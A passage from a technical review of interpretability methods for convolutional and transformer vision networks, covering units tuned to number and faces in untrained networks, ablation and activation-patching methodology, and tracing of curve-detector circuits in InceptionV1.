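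|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Objects | 1–30 | 7 | 9.6% |
| Zhang and Wu | Objects | 1–30 | 20 | About 2% |
| Zhang and Wu | Objects | 1–30 | 80 | 0% |
| Zhang and Wu | None | 1–30 | 7 | 12.8% |
| Zhang and Wu | Number of dots | 1–30 | 100 | About 60% |
| Nasr and Nieder | Objects | 0–4 | 40 | 10.47% |
| Nasr and Nieder | None | 0–4 | 40 | 16.91% |

Zhang and Wu regard number units in an untrained network as absurd, and therefore as proof that the analysis is flawed, whereas Kim and colleagues regard them as a discovery about the origin of the number sense. The untrained-network control can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that the architecture, the images and the selection rule are together enough to produce units that pass, but not which of them is responsible. For example, if the images differ in total edge length, random filters followed by rectification and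 pooling can produce units that respond to that difference.

In the untrained network, Nasr and Nieder found that the preferred numbers clustered at the two ends of the range, as Kim and colleagues had also found and as one would expect from units that respond to more or less of something. The trained network had more units that preferred numbers in the middle. Its average tuning curves were also much more consistent, with a standard error of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the untrained network. Nasr and Nieder conclude that number tuning exists before training but is more mature after it. The evidence that tuning matures is better than the evidence that it exists before training, since the rule used to identify the untrained units is too easy to satisfy.

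Dots on a plain background are also a very simple test. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* examined how groups of units in AlexNet represent the number of objects in real-world scenes. It found that trained and untrained networks differed, and suggested that the ability may depend on learning to separate objects from their background, which an untrained network has had no chance to do.

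A trained network and its untrained control need to be compared using the same images, layer and selection rule, and the control needs many sets of random weights. Nasr and Nieder averaged over 100 sets. Comparing the strength of tuning on held-out images is better than comparing the number of units that pass the selection rule, since more units passed in the untrained network in both studies.

### Face-selective units without training

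Seungdae Baek and colleagues, from the same group at KAIST, made a similar claim about faces in 2021. They showed pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces to an AlexNet with random weights, and found units that responded more to faces than to any other class. The scrambled faces were an important control because they contain the pieces of a face in the wrong arrangement. A classifier using these units' responses could tell faces from the other images.

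However, Baek and colleagues also found units in untrained networks that preferred various other objects. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extended the work to nine object categories, with controls for brightness, contrast, position and size. If random weights produce units for many kinds of object, the face units are not evidence of a built-in mechanism for faces. A large layer with random weights contains thousands of arbitrary features, and some of them will happen to respond more strongly to faces than to chairs.

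The size of a unit's preference for faces matters because even a small preference can be statistically significant. Suppose an experimenter shows a unit 200 faces and 200 chairs, and requires p < 0.001. A difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the two average responses is enough to pass. If the responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen face would excite such a unit more than a randomly chosen chair only 59% of the time. A classifier that combines many of these weak units can still be accurate, so its accuracy does not show that any single unit detects faces.

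Finding units that prefer faces in a trained network doesn't show that training created the preference, because some of it may have been there from the start. Training may still contribute, either by strengthening the units that already favour faces or by overwriting them and building new ones elsewhere in the layer. Counting face-preferring units before and after training can't distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter has to save the network at intervals during training and follow the same units throughout, which Nasr and Nieder also recommend for studying number selectivity.

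Applying the result to real brains requires even more caution. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective areas in visual cortex. An untrained network can show that layered wiring is enough to produce a weak preference for faces, but the monkey study suggests that normal face areas develop only in animals that have seen faces.

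## Deleting and altering units to see what they do

A unit's tuning or label doesn't show what the network uses the unit for. To find out, the experimenter changes the unit's output, runs the test images through the network again and sees which answers change. This takes only a few lines of code, but the result depends on several choices that are easy to make without noticing.

### Choosing units and a replacement value

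In a convolutional layer, experimenters usually silence a whole channel, because silencing one copy of the filter would leave the other copies detecting the same feature elsewhere in the image. Most of the studies below silence whole channels and call each one a "unit".

The simplest replacement value is zero. For a rectified unit that is usually silent, zero is a normal output, but some units are active for nearly every image. Suppose a unit's output is always close to 40, and a unit in the next layer subtracts 30 from it and rectifies the result, giving about 10. Setting the first unit to zero silences the second for every image, even if the small variations around 40 carry no information. Replacing the output with its mean, 40, keeps the second unit's output near 10 and removes only the variation.

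Fixing a unit at its mean output causes problems when the unit is sparse. A unit that gives 100 for 5% of images and 0 for the rest has a mean of 5, a value it never produces. Fixing it at 5 sends a small false signal to the next layer for 95% of images. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted increasing numbers of channels from convolutional networks. They were surprised to find that fixing channels at their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero for their main experiments. The false signals from sparse units may explain this result.

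Setting deleted units to zero sometimes gives nearly the same result as setting them to their average output. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, built AlexNets with two separate streams of convolutional layers, deleted one stream at a time and measured how much more the deletion affected animate classes than inanimate ones. The results from the two methods agreed closely (r = 0.962). Running both versions takes little compute, and a result that appears with only one of them is suspect.

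A third option is to replace the unit's output with its output for a different image. Each replacement is then a value the unit actually produces, although a group of units may end up with a combination of values that no single image would produce.

The experimenter also has to make sure that the deletion silences the unit. Setting a filter's weights and bias to zero does this in AlexNet, but not necessarily in a network with batch normalisation, which subtracts the channel's average, divides by its spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. With an average of 2, a spread of 4, a scale of 1 and an offset of 1, the "deleted" unit gives (0 − 2)/4 + 1 = 0.5 for every image. The experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the activation directly, after normalisation and rectification.

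### Measuring the damage

Deleting a unit can severely reduce accuracy for a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and deleted a Conv5 unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. An overall loss of 0.2 points corresponds to about 73 points summed across the 365 classes, so these two classes account for roughly half of it.

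But the most damaged class is picked from hundreds, and some class will always do badly by chance. Suppose a deletion changes the network's answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, for a random 5% of images. With 200 test images per class, as in this scene dataset, the worst of 365 classes would lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, the worst of 1,000 would lose about 10. The most improved class provides a check, because random changes should produce gains as large as the losses. Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains, while for more than half of their Conv5 units, deletion caused a loss of over 10 points in some class, so chance can't explain most of the damage.

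The usual control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen units. When Zhou and colleagues deleted units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy for a given class, accuracy for that class fell by an average of 28 points after five deletions and more than 40 after ten. Random deletions had a negligible effect. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images.

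Deleting a control set of units should change the next layer's inputs by about as much as deleting the units under study. Matching the number of units does not always ensure this. Suppose a unit's outgoing weights to two units in the next layer are 3 and −4. If its activation falls from 10 to 0, their inputs change by −30 and +40, a total change of √(30² + 40²) = 50. Deleting a unit with the same weights but an activation of 1 produces a total change of only 5. Ten weakly active units are therefore a poor control for ten strongly active ones.

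### How redundancy hides a unit's role

A unit can carry information even if deleting it doesn't change the network's answer. Suppose two units both give 10 when the image contains a face, and a unit in the next layer adds them, subtracts 5, and replaces any negative result with 0. This later unit normally gives 15. Deleting either of the first two reduces its output to 5, which may still be enough to identify the face, but deleting both reduces it to 0. An experimenter who deleted one unit at a time could conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair in a layer with 256 channels takes 32,640 deletions, and testing every set of three takes nearly 2.8 million, so nobody can check all the combinations.

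Dropout during training encourages this kind of redundancy. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their network with dropout in Conv5, silencing a random half of its channels in each training batch. Deleting any one Conv5 unit after training then did much less damage to the class it affected most. Conv5 also had far fewer units that matched a labelled concept, and single deletions in Conv4 did more damage. AlexNet already uses dropout in FC6 and FC7, so deleting single units there probably underestimates what they contribute.

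Researchers can measure redundancy by deleting units in random order and plotting accuracy against the share deleted. Morcos and colleagues did this with small fully connected networks trained with dropout on handwritten digits. Accuracy on the training images hardly fell until the deleted share exceeded the share that dropout had silenced during training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can withstand dropout by making just enough copies of each piece of information.

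The effect of a deletion also depends on whether the network is trained afterward. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that locate and name objects in photographs. When they set half of the weights in the encoder's attention layers to zero after training, the score for locating objects fell by 39 points and the score for naming them by 29, the largest losses for any part they tested. They had expected the encoder to be the least sensitive part, because the inventors of one such model, DETR, had found that removing its entire encoder before training lowered its accuracy score by only 3.9 points, less than some changes to the decoder. A network trained without an encoder can learn to do the encoder's work in its other parts, which a network altered after training has no chance to do.

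The averages are reliable because they cover 100 random choices of weights at each level of damage. Removing even half of the weights in one set of attention layers in DETR's decoder did little harm, and it slightly improved the naming of objects. Random damage shows how much a trained network relies on a component, but not what any unit in that component does.

### Are selective units more important?

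Morcos and colleagues tested the assumption behind much single-unit work, that highly selective units matter most. They used a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated its class selectivity index, deleted it and measured how much the network's error on test images increased.

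Selectivity predicted importance poorly. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting unselective ones. Replacing the index with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes, produced similar results.

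Selectivity rises with depth, while deletions do more damage in early layers, so pooling all layers would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found that most of the negative relationship came from early layers and that later layers showed no relationship. For readers interested in object detectors, the later-layer result is therefore a better summary than the pooled correlation of −0.428.

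Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation made units less selective and networks more resistant to deletions. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that performed best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that performed worst. They concluded that selectivity might even be harmful, and that methods based on highly selective units may mislead.

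Zhou and colleagues repeated the test, measuring both overall accuracy and accuracy on the most damaged class. They confirmed that deleting selective units does little damage to overall accuracy, and less than deleting unselective ones. But the more selective a unit was, the more its deletion lowered accuracy on the most damaged class. Deleting one unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

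They also tested whether a unit's properties predict which class's accuracy will drop most. They trained a simple classifier on the labelled-concept scores of Conv5 units from three networks and tested it on two others with different starting weights. It picked the right class out of 365 for 38.67% of units. Concept labels therefore contain information about what units are for, although most of the predictions were wrong.

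In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that each class depends on a small group of units. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. For each class, they used training images to rank the units by how much deleting each one hurt the network's performance on that class. They then deleted groups of units and tested the network on new images. The table gives the results for ski resorts.

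| Units deleted | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | — |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The test for ski resorts gives equal weight to ski resorts and all other scenes combined, so a network that never labels an image "ski resort" scores 50%. If a network never mislabelled another scene as a ski resort, a score of 81.4% would mean it recognised 63% of the ski resorts, and 53.5% would mean it recognised only 7%. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, deleting a class's 20 most important units reduced the average score to 53.0%, while deleting the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

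These results are largely compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. If a unit matters for only three classes out of 1,000, deleting it can barely change the average accuracy over all 1,000, even if accuracy on those three falls sharply. This explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10 and the digits, where each class makes up about a tenth of the images. Zhou and colleagues tested only networks with hundreds of classes, so the results for small networks remain hard to explain if selective units are especially important.

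The disagreement is also partly about what "selective" means. A snow detector can have low class selectivity, as a dog detector can when judged on single breeds. Bau and colleagues found that the units that match concepts best tend to be important for many classes, while those that matter for only one class or none match less well. Morcos and colleagues had measured selectivity only for classes, and acknowledged that their result might not apply to features such as snow. Bau and colleagues chose their units by the damage that deletion caused and looked at the labels afterwards. Their ski-resort result therefore shows that a few units carry most of what the network needs for a class, but not that searching for selective units would have found them.

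An objection to all these experiments is that any direction in a layer might matter as much as a single unit. To test this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes of the layer's activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated everything back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, deleting a real unit did more damage to the class it affected most than deleting a random direction did. So at least in these networks, the units are not an arbitrary way to divide the layer.

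Deletion tests whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos addressed this in 2020 by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. Penalising it improved test accuracy by over 2% in a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. A network can depend heavily on a bed detector even though it could have learned to recognise bedrooms without one. There is therefore a strong case against encouraging selectivity during training, but a much weaker one against studying selective units in a network that already has them.

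### Separate units for separate tasks

If deleting some units harms face recognition more than object recognition, the units may be specialised for faces, or face recognition may be the more fragile task. Neuropsychologists distinguish these explanations by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain mainly harms one ability and damage to another part mainly harms the other. A difference in fragility alone can't produce both results.

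In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues studied a convolutional network trained to recognise both faces and objects. They ranked its filters by how much each one mattered for each task, then deleted the top-ranked filters for faces and, separately, those for objects. Deleting the face filters impaired face recognition more than object recognition, and deleting the object filters did the reverse. Han and Sereno (2024), in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, cite this work as evidence that specialisation can develop within a single pathway. In their own simulations, networks with two pathways, one trained to identify an object and the other to locate it, were more accurate than networks with a single pathway.

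A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on partly different units, but not how those units contribute. Deleting a transistor from a microprocessor can disable one video game and leave another running, although no transistor is specialised for a game.

The division between streams is less clear in Tamura's two-stream AlexNets. In most of the 16 networks, one stream developed mainly colour-selective filters in its first layer and the other mainly orientation-selective ones, although nothing in the design required this. In one network, deleting the first stream reduced top-5 accuracy from 52% to 22%, and deleting the second reduced it to 29%. Tamura then calculated how often a randomly chosen animate class from the 1,000 ImageNet classes lost more accuracy than a randomly chosen inanimate one, which would be 50% by chance. The result was 54% for the first stream, which was not significant,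 and 67% for the second.

Of the 32 streams in the 16 networks, 27 gave a significant result, and all 27 were more important for animate classes. No stream was significantly more important for inanimate classes, so this is not a double dissociation. Animate classes may be more fragile in general, perhaps because ImageNet has so many similar breeds of dog, but that alone would not explain the differences between streams. The effect was larger for streams with more colour-selective filters (r = 0.59), and when one stream in a network had a large effect on animate classes, the other tended to have a small one (r = −0.91).

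Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, divided the first layer of a similar network into 32 streams with two filters each. Deleting a single stream reduced top-5 accuracy in one network from 44.9% to between 35.3% and 43.9%, depending on the stream. The loss tended to be larger when the two filters were similarly selective for orientation (average r = −0.27 between the difference in selectivity and the loss) or for colour (−0.34). Whether they preferred the same orientation or colour did not affect the loss.

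These correlations are weak, explaining only about 7% and 11% of the variation in the losses. Tamura also did not match the streams for how strongly they drive the next layer, so pairs of similar filters might matter more because they are more active. The measurements cover only the first layer, so we can infer little from them about the object-related units in later layers.

### Raising, adding and restoring activity

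An experimenter can also make a unit more active instead of deleting it. Bau and colleagues did both in a generative adversarial network, a convolutional network that produces images instead of classifying them. In a network that draws churches, deleting 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact, and the network filled in walls that the trees had covered. Activating 20 door units at a chosen position added a door to a building, but did not add one to the sky or a tree. The effect of a unit therefore depends on the activity of the rest of the network, and an experiment at one position or on one image can miss that effect.

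In a classifier, raising a unit's activity can test whether its tuning is a good guide to its role. Grace Lindsay and Kenneth Miller did so in 2018 with a convolutional network that had to detect objects of a given category in difficult images, such as two overlaid photographs. Their method imitates a theory of attention in which neurons become more active if they prefer whatever the animal is looking for. It multiplies each unit's activation by

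1 + βf

where f is the unit's tuning for the category (positive if it responds more than average, negative if less) and β is the strength of attention. With β = 0.4, a unit with f = 0.5 becomes 20% more active, and one with f = −0.5 becomes 20% less active.

They also tried replacing the tuning value with a gradient-based value, which measures whether more activity in the unit would help the network detect the category. In early layers, changes based on tuning affected performance less than changes based on gradients. An early unit may respond strongly to bicycles but have its largest positive weights on connections that lead to "motorcycle". To improve the detection of bicycles, the tuning-based method would raise this unit's activity, while the gradient-based method would lower it.

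In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) found an even larger gap between tuning and usefulness. They studied a transformer for radar images, so their results may not apply to convolutional networks. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the brightness of each point by a random amount. The transformer receives a quarter of an image and reconstructs the rest, and speckle makes its reconstructions worse.

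Singh and Krishna used artificial scenes, for which they knew the correct image. They ran each scene through the network with and without speckle, and then ran the speckled version again while giving chosen units the activations they had for the clean version. They call the result recovery:

recovery = (r_restored − r_speckled) / (r_clean − r_speckled)

where r is the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene. In one set of 72 scenes, r was 0.951 for clean images, 0.678 for speckled ones and 0.801 after restoring 64 units. Recovery was therefore 0.123/0.273, or 45%.

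They chose those 64 units by scoring the 3,072 units in the first layer of the type they studied. Each unit's score was the change in its activation from the speckled to the clean image, multiplied by the gradient of r with respect to that activation. If cleaning the image raises a unit's activation from 2 to 5, and each increase of 1 would raise r by 0.001, the unit scores 0.003. A unit whose activation changes by 30 but has no effect on r scores 0. For comparison, they restored 36 units, spread over all 12 layers, that responded selectively to speckle.

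| Units restored | Source of the clean activations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 36 speckle-selective units | Same scene | −2.5% |
| 64 chosen by gradient | Same scene | 44.1% |
| 64 that speckle changes most | Same scene | 29.1% |
| 64 random units (three sets) | Same scene | 0.2% to 5.1% |
| 64 chosen by gradient | A different scene, with the size of the change matched | −20.2% |

Restoring the units that respond most selectively to the noise made the reconstruction slightly worse. The result with activations from a different scene shows that the size of the intervention alone doesn't explain why the 64 other units help. A change of the same size using activations from the correct scene gave 44.4% recovery.

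But the gap between −2.5% and 44.1% is not a fair measure of how much better gradients are than selectivity. The two sets differ in size and location, and Singh and Krishna tested the 36 units on the same scenes they had used to choose units, but tested the 64 on new scenes. They also arrived at 64 by looking for the smallest set that gave more than half of the recovery from restoring the whole layer, so they could expect a figure of around 40%. In a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of units in each of the deeper layers, choosing by gradient gave 18.8% and choosing by selectivity gave −3.1%.

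These results also do not show that the network does not use its speckle-selective units. If such a unit correctly signals that the image is noisy, setting it to its clean value removes correct information and may well make the reconstruction worse. In another experiment, Singh and Krishna restored the 64 units while holding the 36 speckle-selective units at their speckled values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. Most of the improvement therefore does not require the speckle-selective units to change, but they were still contributing their original signal. Deleting them would test more directly whether the network needs that signal.

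A unit's importance also depends on the task. The same 64 units that improved reconstruction gave no clear benefit when Singh and Krishna used the network to classify types of land cover, where only restoring the whole layer helped.

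## Tracing how a unit's tuning is computed from earlier layers

Recording shows what a unit responds to, and deletion shows what the network uses it for, but neither shows how earlier layers produce the response. Physiologists can rarely find this out for a neuron, because an electrode beside a V4 neuron does not reveal which of the thousands of neurons that connect to it matter, or how much. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* proposes that human vision detects curves with filters built from oriented units, each tilted from the previous one by the same angle, but this is still a hypothesis.

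One way around the problem is to trace a model of the neuron instead. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* describes a team at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton that compressed a network of 60 million parameters to about 10,000 for each neuron it predicts. Researchers can trace a model that small, but the brain may produce the same responses with different wiring.

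In an artificial network, investigators can inspect the weights between units directly. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls a set of units and the weights between them a "circuit", and argues that one can read an algorithm from those weights. Its best-studied example is a family of ten curve detectors in layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet).

### Establishing what the curve units detect

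A weight means little without knowing what the units at both ends respond to, so the work began with tuning. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first synthesised preferred images for the ten units. The images always showed curves, even when they rewarded the program for making the images differ from one another.

They then sorted natural images by the response of one unit, 3b:379, before rectification. Curves like the one in the synthesised image produced the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat or slightly tilted produced weaker positive ones. Straight lines gave values near zero. Curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation gave the most negative values, which recording after rectification would have hidden.

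Many of the images that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each input's activation by its weight, which gives that input's contribution to the unit's value before rectification. They then synthesised pictures of the contributing inputs for individual photographs, and the synthesised pictures showed curves.

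Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images, without seeing the activations of 3b:379. The labels separated cleanly by activation. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves seemed to produce a weak response or none. Its hit rate, which Gale and colleagues would want to see, would therefore look poor. Cammarata and colleagues did not plot the hit rate because they expected labelling errors among the many weak responses to dominate it.

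They instead measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average output, which gives strong responses more weight. If a unit's response is 10 for 10% of images and 500 for 0.1%, the weak responses contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the average and the strong ones 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, so about 1% of the images that activate the unit produce a third of its output. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the average output.

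Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that trigger the unit by mistake. As evidence, they report that pictures of the contributing inputs revealed faint curves in many images labelled as unrelated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unit's largest weights come from line and curve detectors, so a picture of its inputs will tend to look curved whatever the photograph contains. There is good evidence that 3b:379 is mainly a curve detector, but less that it has no other meaningful function.

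Photographs also contain too few clean curves for a systematic test, so the experimenters drew curves and varied their orientation and radius. The most effective curves raised the units' activation up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The units kept responding across a wide range of radii and when the colour changed, and they responded more to a smooth arc than to an angle made of two straight lines. The comparison between arcs and angles matters because Conv2-113, the AlexNet unit with a good curvature fit, had turned out to detect straight edges.

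Rotating a photograph that excited one curve unit gradually silenced that unit and activated the next one in the family. The ten units cover orientations unevenly, with two large gaps partly filled by units that respond to curves at two different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors among the features of a sparse autoencoder, including one in a gap between the single units. Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of the drawn curves could shift the units' responses by several standard deviations.

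### Reading the weights

The following weights are invented, and a real network has far more. They connect three kinds of line detector, at three positions, to a unit that detects an arch, like the top of a circle.

| Line detector | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Level line | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Falling line | −2 | −1 | +2 |

Each line detector outputs 10 if its line is present at that position and 0 otherwise, and the arch unit has a bias of −20. An arch rises on the left, runs level in the middle and falls on the right. Each of these three parts contributes 20, so the arch unit outputs 20 + 20 + 20 − 20 = 40.

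| Pattern (left, middle, right) | Before rectification | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Arch: rising, level, falling | 40 | 40 |
| Arch flattened on the right: rising, level, level | 10 | 10 |
| Straight level line | −20 | 0 |
| Straight rising line | −30 | 0 |
| Cup: falling, level, rising | −40 | 0 |

These patterns rank in much the same order as the photographs for 3b:379, with good curves at the top and opposing curves at the bottom. Swapping the left and right columns of weights turns the arch detector into a cup detector.

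In InceptionV1, the curve units in layer 3b take their main input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer below, 3a. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each 3a unit to each 3b unit. When a 3a curve unit and a 3b curve unit prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid trace out the curve, so the 3b unit responds when small pieces of curve lie along a larger one. When the two units prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

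These negative weights probably also explain why curve units in 3b do not respond to curves turned by 180°, while those in 3a respond weakly. Suppose an early unit gives 10 for an arch and 3 for a cup, and its opposite gives 3 and 10. A late unit that adds the first and subtracts the second gets 7 for an arch and −7 for a cup, and rectification turns the −7 into 0.

The same arrangement of weights recurs across the family, rotated to match each unit's preferred orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show this in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* for four curve units at 90° to one another. They chose these four because their weights were especially clean, so the family as a whole is less tidy. They also traced part of a horizontal line detector's tolerance for colour. The detector receives positive weights from units that detect a change of colour across the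 line, whatever the colours, and negative weights from units that detect a change along it.

The published grids are approximate. InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels from 3a, rectifies the result, and then applies the 5 by 5 filters. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the rectification between them. The same shortcut gave a blank picture for the toy edge detectors. Here it produced an orderly pattern that agrees with the units' measured tuning, so it probably caused little error, but a weight diagram made this way always needs to be checked against measured tuning.

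The high-low frequency detectors in 3a are a better test of the method than curve detectors, because curves are an obvious thing to look for and nobody expected these. They respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and a smooth or blurred area on the other. They receive positive weights from fine-texture units on one side and from coarse-texture units on the other, and this pattern also rotates from one detector to the next. They are useful for finding objects in front of an out-of-focus background, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that they also respond to such changes where there is no object boundary, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong label.

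### Writing the circuit by hand

People can see patterns in weights that have little to do with how the network works. A demanding test of an explanation is to write new weights from it alone and see whether they do the same job. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared these detectors with the original units on drawn curves and found that they approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

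Rohin Shah summarizes the algorithm in the Alignment Newsletter. Edge filters combine into rough lines, these combine into clean lines and small curves, and those combine into the curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights follow the outline of the shape that the next unit detects. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but many of its units are rotated copies of one another, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

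The weights were written by hand without looking at the original ones, so the match is good evidence that the explanation is sufficient to produce curve tuning, but it does not show that the explanation is complete. Shah notes that the hand-written version lacked the original's robustness to colour and texture, so the explanation leaves out whatever makes the original units work on photographs. A stricter test replaces the original units with the hand-written ones and measures how much accuracy the network loses.

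Deleting part of a proposed circuit is also a way to test it. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways in InceptionV1, one for dogs' heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and later units add them together to detect a head facing either way. If this is right, damaging one pathway should mainly affect how the network classifies animals that face that way. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, but does not say how many.

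### How far tracing by hand can go

In 2020, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The first five layers contain 1,056 units, which implies that the group understood about a quarter of the units in the rest of the network. The group was judging its own work, and the time it spent on each unit ranged from a few minutes to months.

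Later layers are harder to explain partly because each explanation depends on the ones before it. An error in the label of a 3a unit carries over into the account of every 3b unit that uses it. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is a worse problem, because each of its connections has several possible meanings. Labels also become more debatable with depth. For example, photographs show that unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant, but without the photographs it looks like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles.

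Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They say that researchers can grasp the main function of most families at a glance, and that the months went into the details. But the images that most activate a unit can mislead, so it is hard to make reliable claims about its function without the slower work.

Even for the curve units, Olah and colleagues admit that they do not understand the role of many small weights. With 256 channels in 3a, one curve unit has 25 × 256 = 6,400 weights. Suppose that 100 of them equal 1, the other 6,300 have a magnitude of 0.05, and every input is 1. The large weights contribute 100. The small ones contribute about 4 in either direction if their signs are random, but 315 if they are all positive. Whether the small weights can be ignored therefore depends on how much their contributions cancel on real images, which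 a diagram of the largest weights cannot show.

There is also little evidence that the example applies to other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well, but say they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Longon wrote in 2025 that the results on how InceptionV1 builds invariance were limited and that other architectures were largely unexplored.

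### Tracing circuits automatically

A program can do part of the searching. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the best-known procedure, Automated Circuit Discovery, which treats the network as a graph of components and connections and works backwards from the output. For each connection, the procedure replaces the signal with one from a corrupted input and measures how much the network's output changes. It removes connections that make little difference, and the remaining ones form the circuit.

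Testing every connection takes a lot of computation, because AlexNet's convolutional layers have about 234,000 of them, even if the whole grid of weights between two channels counts as one. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* therefore scored connections by how much they contribute to a given output unit, and pruned the lowest-scoring ones. It did this for all 1,000 category units and measured how well each pruned circuit could replace the original. A median of 5.0% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score.

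This is a useful measurement of coverage, and it suggests that each category depends on a small part of the network. But 5% of 234,000 is almost 12,000 connections, not counting the fully connected layers. That is too many to inspect by eye, and the units they join may not have labels. The circuit narrows down which connections to examine, but researchers still have to work out what it computes.

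Coarser graphs take less computation to search but explain less. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applied circuit tracking to a six-layer convolutional network that compresses and reconstructs small photographs, using whole layers as the graph's components. The result shows which layers matter for the reconstruction but doesn't explain any unit's tuning.

Automatically extracted circuits can also be used in experiments. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that in 2024 Rajaram and colleagues extracted the parts of vision models responsible for recognising particular concepts, and showed that editing them could change the models' predictions and make the models more robust. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searches vision transformers for connections that are sufficient to recognise a class, and tests these circuits by using them to steer the model. Its corrupted images are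 made by removing the object in a way meant to keep the rest of the picture natural, since obvious damage could change the output for reasons unrelated to the object.

A circuit that matches the network on test images may still fail on slightly different ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) address this with software that can prove that a circuit agrees with the full model for every input in a continuous region around an image, or for a whole range of replacement values in the parts of the network outside the circuit. In tests on several vision models, their circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by standard methods. The guarantees cover only agreement with the model, so a proven circuit can be just as hard to understand as any other.

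Most other recent work traces transformers, often with transcoders, which are substitutes trained to imitate one part of a layer using features that are easier to interpret. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains why this makes tracing simple. Each feature adds its own output pattern to a running total that later layers read, so its direct contribution to a later feature is

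contribution = z (d · e)

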